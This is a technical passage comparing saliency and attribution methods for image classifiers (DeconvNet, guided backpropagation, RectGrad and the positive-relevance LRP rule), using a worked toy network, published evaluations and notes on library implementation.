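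For logit B, rectification changes the signal (−1, 3) to (0, 3). The h units then receive 0, 3 and 3, which rectification leaves unchanged. The signal at h₂ contributes (3, −3) to the inputs and the signal at h₃ contributes (−3, 3), so the map is (0, 0). A reader would conclude from this map that neither input matters to logit B, although its gradient is (3, −5). Without the contribution of h₃, the map would be (3, −3), which has the same signs as the gradient.

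The two units respond to opposite differences, x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁, so no input can activate both. The forward mask keeps only the unit that is active for the current input. DeconvNet adds the effects of both units as if they were active at the same time.

The errors in these two maps come from both the missing forward mask and rectification, which removes negative signal. A third logit, C = g₁ + 2g₂, separates the two effects. At (2, 1) it equals 4, and in the surrounding region it simplifies to 2x₁, so its gradient is (2, 0). The g units receive (1, 2) and the h units receive (1, 1, 3). None of these values is negative, so rectification removes nothing, and applying the forward mask would give exactly the gradient. Without the mask, DeconvNet lets the 3 through at h₃, which adds (−3, 3) to the map and turns it into (−1, 3). The score of x₁ has the wrong sign, and x₂, which has no effect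 on C in this region, gets the larger score.

C is also the sum of A and B. The gradients for A and B add up to the gradient for C, since (−1, 5) + (3, −5) = (2, 0). But the DeconvNet maps for A and B add up to (0, 4), while the map for C is (−1, 3).

Wang and colleagues criticise DeconvNet because it cannot identify features with a negative influence on the output. A DeconvNet map can contain negative scores, as it does for logit C, because no rectification follows the last filtering step, but these scores do not reliably indicate a negative influence.

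### How the image enters the map

The formula W₁ᵀ ReLU(W₂ᵀ ReLU(w)) contains only weights, and the example network has no pooling layers, so its DeconvNet maps are the same for every input.

| Map | At (2, 1) | At (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of A | (−1, 5) | (1, 3) |
| DeconvNet map of A | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |
| Gradient of B | (3, −5) | (−3, 1) |
| DeconvNet map of B | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) point out in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* that, in general, the image affects a DeconvNet map only through the starting value and the pooling positions. Without pooling layers, the map shows features that are salient on average and does not explain an individual image. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) reports a matching result for a trained network without max pooling, where DeconvNet produced no sharp, recognisable structure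 from the higher layers.

Samek and colleagues also point out that no formula connects the scores in a DeconvNet map to the network's output. In the example network, gradient times input adds up to the logits, 3 for A and 1 for B, but the same calculation with the DeconvNet maps gives 4 and 0. In a deep network, a few large values can also dominate the map, because nothing rescales the signal from layer to layer.

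They do suggest that rectification might help DeconvNet represent a whole object and not just local details, because it changes the signal continuously, while the forward mask switches abruptly between 0 and 1. But in their tests on three photograph datasets, layer-wise relevance propagation explained classifications better than DeconvNet or the gradient.

### Pooling positions, masks and the chosen unit

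A DeconvNet picture depends on the chosen unit, the pooling positions and the treatment of the ReLUs. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) varied these separately in *Salient deconvolutional networks*. They built eight versions of the backward pass from three two-way choices: whether to return the signal to the recorded pooling positions or to the centre of each region, whether to apply the forward mask, and whether to rectify the backward signal.

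With recorded positions, the forward mask alone gives the gradient and rectification alone gives DeconvNet. Using both gives DeSaliNet. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) point out in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* that DeSaliNet was a reinvention of guided backpropagation.

Mahendran and Vedaldi first compared the eight versions on a photograph of a trilobite. Only the versions that rectified the backward signal recovered the edges of the image. Adding the forward mask made the picture much sharper, but using the recorded positions made only a slight difference. With both masks, the trilobite was still recognisable when the signal was sent to the centre of each pooling region instead of the recorded position, and the picture was arguably crisper than DeconvNet's.

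The pooling positions nevertheless contain more information about the image than the forward masks do. Mahendran and Vedaldi showed this by training networks to reconstruct an image from a classifier's output plus the pooling positions, the forward masks, or both. Reconstructions with the pooling positions had 36% less error than those with the forward masks, and using both reduced the error by another 15%. A sharp map therefore doesn't necessarily use more information about the image.

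Mahendran and Vedaldi's most damaging result for DeconvNet is that its pictures depend little on the chosen unit. They ran one photograph through AlexNet, kept its pooling positions and masks fixed, and started the backward pass from the most active unit, another unit picked at random, and a random positive mixture of all the units in the layer. The pictures barely differed, especially when the pass started from the last layer before the softmax. The same was true of the gradient and DeSaliNet. They judged this by eye, but if a random mixture gives nearly the same picture as one unit, the picture is little help in understanding that unit.

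This weakens the interpretation of Zeiler and Fergus's projections. They selected the nine images that activated each feature map most, so the images already represented it before the backward pass, and some of a projection's apparent meaning could come from that selection. Mahendran and Vedaldi note that generating an image from random noise to maximise a unit's activation avoids this problem, because the masks and pooling positions change along with the image.

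Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, likewise say that the plain gradient, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation each produce nearly identical maps for different classes. Arras and colleagues are less concerned, because a classifier detects the important features for every class in the same layers and combines them into separate class scores only at the end. Similar maps may therefore partly reflect how the network works. This defence is reasonable for photographs of a single object, but it does not make the maps useful for finding out why the network preferred one class to another.

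Finally, Mahendran and Vedaldi measured how well each map locates the main object in a photograph. They used 4,276 ImageNet images with hand-marked outlines and passed each map to a segmentation algorithm, much as Simonyan and colleagues had done. The table shows the overlap between the predicted and true object areas as a percentage of their combined area. The baseline used the same blurred spot for every image in place of the map.

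| Map | AlexNet | VGG-16, a deeper network |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 57.07 | 56.33 |
| DeSaliNet (both masks) | 55.57 | 56.25 |
| DeconvNet | 48.26 | 48.16 |
| Blurred spot | 46.27 | 46.27 |

DeconvNet did only slightly better than the blurred spot on this measure, and it classified fewer pixels correctly. Its maps from the last layer were almost uniform, although it used the same pooling positions as the other two methods. Mahendran and Vedaldi conclude that picking out the foreground requires the forward masks as well as the pooling positions. DeSaliNet did no better than the gradient, despite its much sharper maps. Mahendran and Vedaldi suspect that the segmentation algorithm works better with diffuse maps, because a map concentrated on an object's edges can leave holes in the middle.

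## Guided backpropagation and RectGrad

### A network without pooling

DeSaliNet, which applies both masks, is the same rule as guided backpropagation. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues proposed the rule two years earlier in *Striving for Simplicity*, a paper mainly about which parts of a convolutional network are necessary.

They found max pooling unnecessary. They replaced each pooling layer with a convolution whose filters move two pixels at a time, which shrinks the feature maps by about the same amount. On CIFAR-10, the error of their best architecture fell from 9.74% to 9.08%. Much of this gain came from the extra layers, since a version that kept pooling and added the convolutions had an error of 9.31%. On ImageNet, a 12-layer network without pooling had a top-1 error of 41.2%, close to AlexNet's 40.7%, with about a sixth of the parameters.

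DeconvNet relies on recorded pooling positions to bring information about the image into the backward pass, and this network had none. This helped in the first three layers, because the maps showed the pattern each filter responds to in general. They also showed that the simple edge detectors usually found in a network's first layer appeared only in the third. According to Springenberg and colleagues, DeconvNet failed in the higher layers because a unit there responds to many different patterns, so no single picture can represent it. To show what activated such a unit in a particular photograph, the backward pass needs information from that photograph, which the forward masks can supply.

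### The algorithm

Guided backpropagation has four steps:

1. Run the forward pass and record which ReLU units are active.
2. Start the backward signal at the chosen logit, as in ordinary backpropagation. (The documentation of the Xplique library, Xplique's *Guided Backpropagation*, also recommends starting before the softmax.)
3. At each ReLU layer, set the signal to zero at every unit that is inactive or receives a negative signal.
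4. Multiply by the transposed weights to reach the layer below, and return to step 3 until the signal reaches the input.

For two hidden layers without pooling, the map is W₁ᵀ D₁ ReLU(W₂ᵀ D₂ ReLU(w)). This is the DeconvNet formula with the forward masks D₁ and D₂ put back. The table shows the signal as it passes through the example network at the input (2, 1).

| Step | Logit A | Logit B |
|---|---|---|
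| Signal at g | (2, −1) | (−1, 3) |
| After both masks | (2, 0) | (0, 3) |
| Signal at h | (2, −2, 2) | (0, 3, 3) |
| After both masks | (2, 0, 0) | (0, 3, 0) |
| Guided backpropagation map | (2, 2) | (3, −3) |
| Plain gradient | (−1, 5) | (3, −5) |
| Sum of map times input | 6 | 3 |
| Logit | 3 | 1 |

The forward mask blocks the inactive unit h₃, which had distorted the DeconvNet maps. For logit B, DeconvNet gave (0, 0), while guided backpropagation gives each input the same sign as the gradient does. The guided map also depends on the image again. At input (1, 2), it is (0, 4) for logit A and (−3, 3) for logit B.

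For logit A, however, the score of x₁ has the wrong sign. Raising x₁ lowers A, yet the map gives x₁ a score of 2, the same as x₂. Multiplying each score by its input and adding the products gives 6, twice the logit.

Springenberg and colleagues compared the pictures from guided backpropagation, DeconvNet and the plain gradient. They added max pooling to their ImageNet network after training so that DeconvNet would have pooling positions to use. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without the positions, but DeconvNet failed completely without them. Adding the pooling late could have put DeconvNet at a disadvantage, so they repeated the comparison on a network trained with max pooling. Guided backpropagation again gave cleaner pictures.

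Springenberg and colleagues judged the results by eye and illustrated each comparison with four photographs. This is enough to show that the maps are sharper, but it does not test whether the highlighted pixels affected the output. They call the result of both methods "an imputed version" of the gradient and do not claim to have computed the true one.

### Overriding the ReLU in code

Software can implement guided backpropagation and DeconvNet by changing ordinary backpropagation only at the ReLUs. Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch, does this with hooks, which are functions that run whenever the backward pass goes through a chosen part of the network. At each ReLU, the hook receives the signal before and after the ordinary backward step, which applies the forward mask. A flag in the code selects the method. For guided backpropagation, the hook sets negative values in the "after"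 signal to zero. For DeconvNet, it bypasses the forward mask by using the "before" signal instead, and sets negative values in that signal to zero.

PyTorch programmers can write a ReLU either as a module, which is an object stored in the network, or as a function call. Captum's *FAQ* warns that guided backpropagation and DeconvNet do not work properly with function calls, because the hooks need a module to attach to. A function call keeps its ordinary backward step. If every ReLU is a function call, the program returns the plain gradient, mislabeled as the output of the chosen method. If only some are, the result mixes the ordinary and modified backward rules. With a function call at g and a module at h, the example network's map for B would be (4, −4) instead of (3, −3).

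An easy way to replace the function calls is to create a single ReLU module and use it at every layer. In a PyTorch forum thread, *Guided backprop*, a user asked whether this was safe for guided backpropagation but got no answer. Reuse does no harm in ordinary training because a ReLU is stateless, as a reply in another thread, *Is it okay to reuse activation function modules in the network architecture?*, points out. It should also be safe for guided backpropagation if the hook runs at every call and only clips the signal it receives there.

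A shared ReLU module can give wrong results when the code saves the forward mask itself and keeps one record per module. Each call overwrites the previous mask, so only the last layer's mask is left after the forward pass. Suppose the example network had a third g unit with all its weights zero, so that both hidden layers had three units. At the input (1, 2), the forward mask would be (1, 0, 1) at h and (1, 1, 0) at g. The program would use the g mask in both places and return (2, 2) for logit A instead of (0, 4). It would raise no error, because the two masks have the same length.

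Facebook's *Source code for torchray.attribution.guided_backprop* avoids the problem by replacing the ReLU with a function that saves its input separately at each call. The machine-learning library Olympus also prevents overwriting by keeping saved activations in a stack, but this gives the right mask only if the backward pass visits the calls in reverse order. Captum warns against reusing modules for another method, DeepLIFT, and notes that attribution to a reused layer generally covers only the last time it ran.

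### The gradient of a smaller network

Setting a unit's backward signal to zero has the same effect on the map as deleting the unit from the network. The guided backpropagation map is therefore the exact gradient of a smaller network. One can construct that network by running the input through the original, fixing every gate at its current value, and then working down from the logit, deleting each unit that receives a negative signal from the remaining units above it.

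For logit A, this deletes g₂, which receives −1, and then h₂, which receives −2 from g₁. Of the active units, only h₁ and g₁ remain, and the logit of the smaller network is 2(x₁ + x₂). Its gradient is (2, 2), and its value at (2, 1) is 6, which explains the total in the table. For logit B, only h₂ and g₂ remain, and the smaller network computes 3(x₁ − x₂), which is 3 at (2, 1).

The gates have to stay fixed because deleting a unit changes the pre-activations above it. Without h₂, the pre-activation of g₁ rises from 2 to 3, so its gate stays open. In other networks, a deletion could close a gate that was open.

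The deletions depend on both the input and the class. The smaller networks for A and B have no active hidden unit in common, so comparing their maps means comparing two different networks. For C = g₁ + 2g₂, the sum of A and B, no unit receives a negative signal, so the guided map equals the gradient, (2, 0). Adding the maps for A and B gives (5, −1).

### Positive signals and positive paths

The map differs from the sum over the positive paths, which is (2, 5) for logit A. It leaves out the two positive paths from x₂ through h₂, because each has two negative weights and the backward pass stops at the first one it reaches, at g₂ on one path and at h₂ on the other. The map can also include negative paths. For logit B, the −3 for x₂ comes from the path through g₂ and h₂, whose weights are 3, 1 and −1. As in DeconvNet, nothing rectifies the signal after the last multiplication, so a negative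 weight between the input and the first hidden layer keeps its full effect on the map.

In guided backpropagation, a path contributes to the map if every hidden unit on it is active and receives a positive total backward signal. The method is often described, incorrectly, as requiring every weight on the path to be positive. Joshi and Guerzhoy (2023), in *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks*, illustrate it with a path whose weights are all positive and write that the pixels shown only activate features and never depress them.

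This allows some paths that include negative weights and stops some paths that have no negative weights. For logit C, h₂ receives −1 from g₁ and 2 from g₂. The total is positive, so the path through g₁ and h₂ to x₁ contributes to the map, although its weights are 1, −1 and 1. For a logit 2g₁ + g₂, h₂ would receive −2 from g₁ and 1 from g₂. The total would be negative, so the path through g₂ and h₂ to x₁ would be stopped, although all its weights are 1.

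Joshi and Guerzhoy also state a weaker condition, which is correct. A pixel can have a positive score only if at least one path from it to the logit has active units and positive weights throughout. The signals that remain after masking are never negative, so a positive total must include at least one positive signal multiplied by a positive weight. The same argument applies to the unit that sent that signal, and so on up to the logit.

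*White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification Tasks* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2021) describes the same rectification step in DeconvNet as a way to pass back only positive influences on the output. In guided backpropagation, this description is correct for hidden units if "influence" refers to the smaller network, but not for the inputs, as the score of x₂ for logit B shows.

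### The missing negative evidence

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, object that DeconvNet and guided backpropagation can fail to highlight inputs that lower the output. Their method, DeepLIFT, compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input and divides the difference in output among the input features. It can also keep positive and negative contributions separate.

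One of their examples shows that discarding negative signals can also remove supporting evidence. The network has one hidden unit, h = ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), and the output y = 1 − h. The output rises with both inputs until their sum reaches 1 and then stays at 1.

| Input | Output | Plain gradient | Guided backpropagation | DeepLIFT, reference (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.2) | 0.4 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0.2, 0.2) |
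| (1, 1) | 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |

At (1, 1), the gradient is zero because of saturation, but guided backpropagation's map is zero at every input. The only path to the output goes through a weight of −1, where the backward pass stops. Both inputs raise the output by suppressing a unit that lowers it, so every path has two negative weights.

Shrikumar and colleagues add that Guided Grad-CAM has the same limitation. It multiplies a guided backpropagation map by Grad-CAM's coarser heatmap, which comes from the last convolutional layer, so any score that is zero in the guided backpropagation map stays zero.

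Joshi and Guerzhoy defend the omission. They argue that if a pixel raises the output by suppressing a feature, it provides evidence that the feature is absent. Any photograph lacks many features and contains only a few, so a useful map should focus on those that are present.

Joshi and Guerzhoy applied the method to a network that detects which way up a photograph is. The network was right for 98.5% of test images from the SUN-397 scene collection, compared with 92.4% for the best earlier method. The map highlighted the outline of a light fixture in one indoor photograph that the network oriented correctly, and a wine glass in another that it oriented wrongly. They suggest that the network mistook the glass for a light fixture, although they call such interpretations speculative. A map of supporting evidence suits this task because the user wants to know what led the network to its answer.

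In the example network, this defence can justify the drop in x₂'s score for logit A from 5 to 2, which happens because the map leaves out the evidence that x₂ provides by suppressing h₂. But h₂ is active at (2, 1), so it is not an absent feature, and leaving it out also changes the score of x₁ from −1 to 2. Someone who wanted only supporting evidence might prefer separate totals for the positive and negative paths, which are 2 and 3 for x₁, but the map shows only the 2.

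### Irrelevant features and RectGrad

Guided backpropagation deletes active units with a negative signal and keeps those with a positive signal, however little they contribute. RectGrad, which Kim and colleagues proposed in 2019, can also delete units with small positive contributions. They believed that irrelevant features pass through the ReLU gates and make maps noisy, and they designed RectGrad to remove these features. They supported this view with the random-patch experiment and by testing how background features in an image affect the output.

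The second experiment used 100 CIFAR-10 images that a network had classified correctly, ten from each class. They outlined the object in each image, then switched off more and more activations at intermediate layers, either in the object or in the background, in 50 random orders. Each time, they recorded the difference between the correct logit and the largest other logit. Switching off object features reduced this difference more than switching off background features did.

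The layers' feature maps, however, showed no clear tendency to keep object features and drop background ones. Kim and colleagues conclude that the network passes features on regardless of their relevance. They compared the feature maps only by eye and left measuring them to later work. The experiment also shows only that background features matter less than object features, not that they are irrelevant.

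They then followed the plain gradient from the output towards the pixels in Inception v4, a deep ImageNet network. The background signal was relatively small in the upper layers and grew towards the input. They infer that removing weak scores from the finished map is too late, and that a method has to remove irrelevant units at every layer.

### The RectGrad rule

RectGrad gives each unit an importance score, which is its activation a multiplied by its backward signal s. At each ReLU layer, the rule is:

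pass s if a × s > τ, otherwise pass 0,

where τ is a threshold. The score is the hidden-layer version of gradient times input. In the plain gradient calculation for logit A, the scores are 4 and −1 at g and 6, −3 and 0 at h. Both sets add up to the logit, 3.

Kim and colleagues justify the product with an example in which the output is a₁ + 10a₂ − 100a₃ + 1000a₄ plus a constant, and the activations are (3, 2, 1, 0). The table shows which unit each possible criterion would rank highest.

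| Criterion | Scores | Highest-ranked unit |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 3, 2, 1, 0 | a₁ |
| Backward signal | 1, 10, −100, 1000 | a₄ |
| Absolute value of the product | 3, 20, 100, 0 | a₃ |
| Product | 3, 20, −100, 0 | a₂ |

Ranking units by activation alone leaves out the weights, and ranking them by the backward signal alone puts an inactive unit first, much as DeconvNet passes signal through h₃. The absolute product ranks a₃ first, which has the largest effect but lowers the output. Kim and colleagues choose the signed product because a classifier's prediction is the class with the largest logit, so they count a unit as important if it raises that logit. They also tried the absolute product in the lower layers, and in several photographs it highlighted the background or missed the object's distinctive features.

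Because of this choice, the objection about negative evidence still applies to RectGrad. Its last step multiplies the signal at the input by the input itself and sets negative results to zero, so a RectGrad map in this form has no negative scores.

### DeconvNet and guided backpropagation as special cases

Kim and colleagues prove that with τ = 0, RectGrad is guided backpropagation followed by the same last step. The output a of a ReLU is never negative, so a × s is greater than zero exactly when a and s are both greater than zero. These are the conditions for the forward and backward masks.

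For DeconvNet, they replace a with a + ε, where ε is a small positive number. Because a + ε is always positive, (a + ε) × s is positive exactly when s is, so only the backward mask remains. DeconvNet is therefore a special case of a slightly altered rule, and no choice of threshold in the original rule reproduces it for every network.

For logit A with τ = 0, the scores at g are 4 and −1, so only g₁ remains. The scores at h are then 6, −2 and 0, so only h₁ remains. The signal at the input is (2, 2), as in guided backpropagation, and multiplying by the input gives (4, 2).

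A threshold above zero can give a positive score to an input that has no local effect on the logit. For logit C, the scores at h are 3, 1 and 0. With a threshold of 0 at both layers, h₁ and h₂ remain, and the finished map is (4, 0). Raising the threshold at h to 2 removes h₂ and changes the map to (2, 1). In the full network, C does not depend on x₂ in this region because the effects of x₂ through h₁ and h₂ cancel. The higher threshold removes only the effect through h₂, so x₂ receives a positive score.

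A threshold below zero causes a different problem. An inactive unit has a score of 0, which is above the threshold, so it passes its signal on. With τ = −0.5 at both layers, h₃ passes its signal for logit A, and the signal at the input is (0, 4), the same as the DeconvNet map.

### Choosing the threshold

Kim and colleagues set τ at each layer to the qth percentile of that layer's scores, which prevents the signal from disappearing altogether during the backward pass. With q = 98, for example, about 2% of the units in a layer pass their signal on.

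They tried different values of q on three ImageNet photographs of cabbage butterflies. At q = 0, the maps were incomprehensible, possibly because τ is then negative and inactive units can pass their signal on. The maps improved up to q = 20 and changed little between 20 and 80. Between 80 and 90, the maps highlighted the butterfly and nearby flowers or grass. Above 95, they highlighted mainly the spots on its wings.

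The long stretch without change probably occurs because most units are inactive and have a score of 0, so the threshold is about 0 for a wide range of percentiles. In that range, RectGrad is the same as guided backpropagation times input, and it becomes a distinct method only at a higher q. The user then chooses whether to show the whole butterfly or only its spots.

Kim and colleagues also made two adjustments to RectGrad. The first blocks the signal at the image border. Convolutional layers usually surround their input with zeros, which can produce unusually high activations at the border, and the signal could concentrate there because high activations mean high importance scores. The second adjustment, which is optional, smooths the rough maps that a hard threshold produces. At each max-pooling layer, it divides the signal among the units in proportion to their activations instead of sending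 it all to the largest.

### How RectGrad performed

Kim and colleagues tested whether high-scoring pixels are useful for classification by removing pixels from CIFAR-10 images and training new networks on the altered images. In Remove and Retrain (ROAR), they replaced the highest-scoring pixels with a constant value, which should make accuracy fall quickly if the map is good. In Keep and Retrain (KAR), they replaced the lowest-scoring pixels, which should leave accuracy high if the map is good. They removed 10% to 90% of the pixels and trained three networks for each fraction. The table summarises the accuracy curves, and lower is better in both columns.

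| Map | ROAR, area under the curve | KAR, area over the curve |
|---|---|---|
| RectGrad | 0.5385 | 0.3382 |
| Gradient times input | 0.5408 | 0.4176 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5428 | 0.4185 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.5504 | 0.4270 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.5519 | 0.3928 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.5536 | 0.4444 |
| Random scores | 0.5562 | 0.4438 |
| Plain gradient | 0.5568 | 0.4455 |

RectGrad has the best result in both columns, but its lead in ROAR is only 0.0023, which is weak evidence with three networks per fraction. Its lead in KAR is much larger. The plain gradient does slightly worse than random scores, which fits the complaint that its bright pixels are a poor guide to the evidence in an image.

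Part of RectGrad's advantage over guided backpropagation may come from multiplying by the input, which alone improves the plain gradient's KAR result by 0.028. RectGrad's KAR result is 0.089 better than guided backpropagation's, about three times that improvement, so the threshold probably helps too. The most informative comparison would be with guided backpropagation times input, which is RectGrad at τ = 0, but the table does not include it.

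Kim and colleagues also repeated the random-patch experiment and added up the absolute scores inside the patch. RectGrad with the smoother pooling rule gave the patch the lowest total, followed closely by ordinary RectGrad and DeepLIFT. Here the patch was the same in every image. A network can treat a constant patch like a bias, so training may do little to reduce its response to those pixels. A low total is therefore a good sign if the map is meant to show which pixels help distinguish the classes, but not if it is meant to show how the output would respond to a change in the patch.

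In other tests on CIFAR-10, RectGrad placed less of its total score on the background than the other methods did, and its scores varied less between neighbouring pixels. Sparse maps tend to do well on these measures, so Kim and colleagues also kept only the top 5% of scores in the competing maps and found that RectGrad still did better.

Finally, Kim and colleagues tested whether the maps depended on the class, because other researchers had argued that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the image instead of explaining the decision. They altered ImageNet photographs imperceptibly, but enough to change the predicted class. RectGrad's maps often changed substantially, and the researchers judged that only those maps matched the new classes. In some cases, however, no method's map changed much. Because the test changes both the image and the chosen logit, some of the change in a map could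 come from ReLU gates that flipped. Explaining two different logits for the same photograph would have isolated the effect of the class.

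## The positive-relevance rule and the loss of class information

The positive-relevance rule ignores every connection that lowers a unit's pre-activation, so it discards signal in the linear layers, whereas guided backpropagation, DeconvNet and RectGrad discard it at the ReLU layers. In a deep network, the rule tends to give almost the same attribution map for every class.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

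The rule belongs to layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015. In LRP, the score that a unit receives is its relevance, and the chosen logit starts with its own value. In the basic rule, each unit divides its relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions to its pre-activation:

Rᵢ = sum over j of (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ.

Here Rⱼ and zⱼ are the relevance and pre-activation of unit j in the upper layer, aᵢ is the activation of unit i in the lower layer, and wᵢⱼ is the weight between them. Without biases, the shares of each upper unit's relevance add up to 1, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. With biases, part of the relevance is assigned to the bias terms and never reaches the inputs.

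For logit A in the example network at (2, 1), g₁ contributes 4 and g₂ contributes −1, for a total of 3. The pre-activation of g₁ is 3 − 1 = 2, so g₁ passes 6 to h₁ and −2 to h₂, and g₂ passes its −1 to h₂. The h layer then has relevances (6, −3, 0), and the inputs receive (−2, 5), which equals gradient times input.

The alpha-beta rule divides positive and negative contributions separately:

Rᵢ = sum over j of (α × pᵢⱼ − β × nᵢⱼ) × Rⱼ,

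where pᵢⱼ is unit i's share of the positive contributions to unit j, and nᵢⱼ is its share of the negative contributions. Users choose α and β so that α − β = 1, which keeps the total constant if every unit has contributions of both signs. A common choice is α = 2 and β = 1. The positive-relevance rule, also known as the z-plus rule, is the case α = 1 and β = 0:

Rᵢ = sum over j of pᵢⱼ × Rⱼ.

### Deep Taylor decomposition and Excitation Backprop

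Two other methods use the same rule. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) approximate each unit separately with a Taylor expansion, which is easier than expanding the whole network. They require the scores to add up to the output and never to be negative. As they acknowledge, the second requirement amounts to assuming that no pixel is evidence against the class. They also point out that these requirements do not determine the map, since giving every pixel the same score would satisfy both, and so would giving the whole score to the first pixel. The meaning of the map therefore depends on the propagation rule.

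Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, describe the rule as a random walk. The walk starts at the chosen output and moves down one layer at a time. From each unit, it moves to one of that unit's inputs with a probability proportional to the input's activation times the weight, and it never follows a negative weight. A unit's score is the probability that the walk visits it. They wanted to locate objects in photographs, so they usually stopped at an intermediate convolutional layer and added up the scores at each position.

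### Filtering connections instead of signals

Only g₁ contributes positively to logit A, so it receives all 3 units of relevance. These go to h₁, the only positive contributor to g₁. The pre-activation of h₁ is 2 + 1, so the map is (2, 1). For logit B, the single unit of relevance goes to g₂, then to h₂. Only x₁ contributes positively to h₂, so the map is (1, 0).

The table compares the maps for the two classes. A cosine of 1 means the maps point in the same direction, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

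| Map | Logit A | Logit B | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (−1, 5) | (3, −5) | −0.94 |
| Gradient times input | (−2, 5) | (6, −5) | −0.88 |
| Guided backpropagation | (2, 2) | (3, −3) | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation times input | (4, 2) | (6, −3) | 0.60 |
| Positive-relevance rule | (2, 1) | (1, 0) | 0.89 |

The positive-relevance rule gives the most similar maps. Relevance already includes the size of the input, so the fairest comparison is with the two maps that are multiplied by the input. Guided backpropagation has a cosine of 0.60 when multiplied by the input, so the multiplication accounts for more than half of the gap between 0 and 0.89.

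For logit B, guided backpropagation gives x₂ a score of −3 through a negative connection. The positive-relevance rule applies to each connection separately, so x₂ gets 0. Under this rule, when the inputs are positive, a path contributes to the map only if every weight on it is positive. People often wrongly attribute this condition to guided backpropagation. The rule needs no separate forward mask because an inactive unit contributes nothing and so receives no relevance.

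Removing negative connections can also assign the score to the wrong input. Near (2, 1), g₁ equals 2x₂ and does not depend on x₁, because x₁ raises it through h₁ and lowers it by the same amount through h₂. If we explain g₁ as an output, gradient times input gives (0, 2). The positive-relevance rule ignores h₂ and gives (1.33, 0.67), so x₁ gets twice the score of x₂ despite having no effect on g₁ near this point.

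### The shrinking cone

In the example network at (2, 1), each unit of relevance at g₁ reaches the inputs as (0.67, 0.33), and each unit at g₂ reaches them as (1, 0). A logit only determines how much relevance g₁ and g₂ receive, and neither amount can be negative if the logit is positive. The map for any positive logit is therefore a mixture of these two patterns and lies in a wedge about 27° wide, with the maps for A and B on its two edges. In these maps, x₂ cannot receive more than half the score of x₁, whatever the output weights are.

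In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf prove that this wedge, or cone in higher dimensions, narrows to a single direction as the number of layers grows. The shares in each layer form a matrix Z with no negative entries. The map is the product Z₁Z₂…Zₙ multiplied by the relevance at the top, and each column of the product is the map obtained when all the relevance starts at one unit.

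Suppose every layer has two units, and each unit passes two thirds of its relevance to the unit directly below it and one third to the other. The matrix for each layer then has columns (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3). The table shows the product of these matrices for different numbers of layers.

| Layers | Map from the first unit | Map from the second unit | Angle between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.667, 0.333) | (0.333, 0.667) | 36.9° |
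| 2 | (0.556, 0.444) | (0.444, 0.556) | 12.7° |
| 3 | (0.519, 0.481) | (0.481, 0.519) | 4.2° |
| 5 | (0.502, 0.498) | (0.498, 0.502) | 0.5° |

After five layers, where the relevance started has little effect on how it is distributed. Negative entries can prevent this. If the second column is (−1/3, 2/3) instead, the two columns are perpendicular and stay so after any number of layers.

The proof tracks the widest angle between the columns of the matrix product. Each added layer replaces the columns with non-negative combinations of the old ones. The new columns lie inside the cone spanned by the old ones, so the widest angle cannot grow. Sixt and colleagues show that it shrinks to zero if the matrices approach a limit that has no zero column and no two perpendicular columns. The product then approaches a rank-one matrix cγᵀ, where c and γ are fixed vectors. Multiplying this matrix by any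 starting relevance v gives c times the scalar γᵀv, so the class can change the size and sign of the map but not its pattern.

The exception for perpendicular columns applies when units share no inputs. Between g and h in the example network, g₁ passes all its relevance to h₁ and g₂ passes all of its to h₂, so the angle stays at 90°. The angle shrinks only in the next step, because h₁ and h₂ both pass relevance to x₁.

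Convolutions have a similar limitation. A 1 × 1 filter takes its input from a single position, so the maps converge separately at each position. The class can therefore still affect how much relevance each position receives. Larger filters overlap and mix positions, but more slowly than fully connected layers.

The theorem concerns an infinite product, so it does not establish how close a real network comes to rank one. To estimate how fast the product converges, Sixt and colleagues multiplied random matrices with the dimensions of the layers in VGG-16, treating every filter as 1 × 1. With non-negative entries, the columns converged exponentially fast and were identical to within rounding error after seven multiplications, even when half of the entries were zero.

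### Measuring convergence in trained networks

To measure convergence in trained networks, Sixt and colleagues replaced the relevance at an upper layer with two random vectors and passed both down to the input. At each layer, they calculated the cosine between the two results, a measure they call cosine similarity convergence. In convolutional layers, they calculated it separately at each position. A value close to 1 means that even large changes at the upper layer barely affect the pattern of the map.

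The experiments covered a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 and two ImageNet networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, which has skip connections. They used 200 validation images for each network and five random vectors per image.

The basic LRP rule and DeepLIFT did not converge. All the other modified rules reached a cosine of at least 0.99, although the alpha-beta rule with α = 5 and β = 4 converged less strongly on VGG-16. The positive-relevance rule was among the fastest to converge. Its median cosine was within a millionth of 1 even in the six-layer network, so the problem does not require a very deep network.

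Their random-logit test is closer to what a user would notice. It compares the maps for the correct class and a randomly chosen class on the same image, using SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical images. Unlike Kim and colleagues' test of RectGrad, it changes only the logit. The score was very close to 1 for the methods that converged and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. For one photograph of a cat and a dog, the positive-relevance maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on VGG-16 looked the same.

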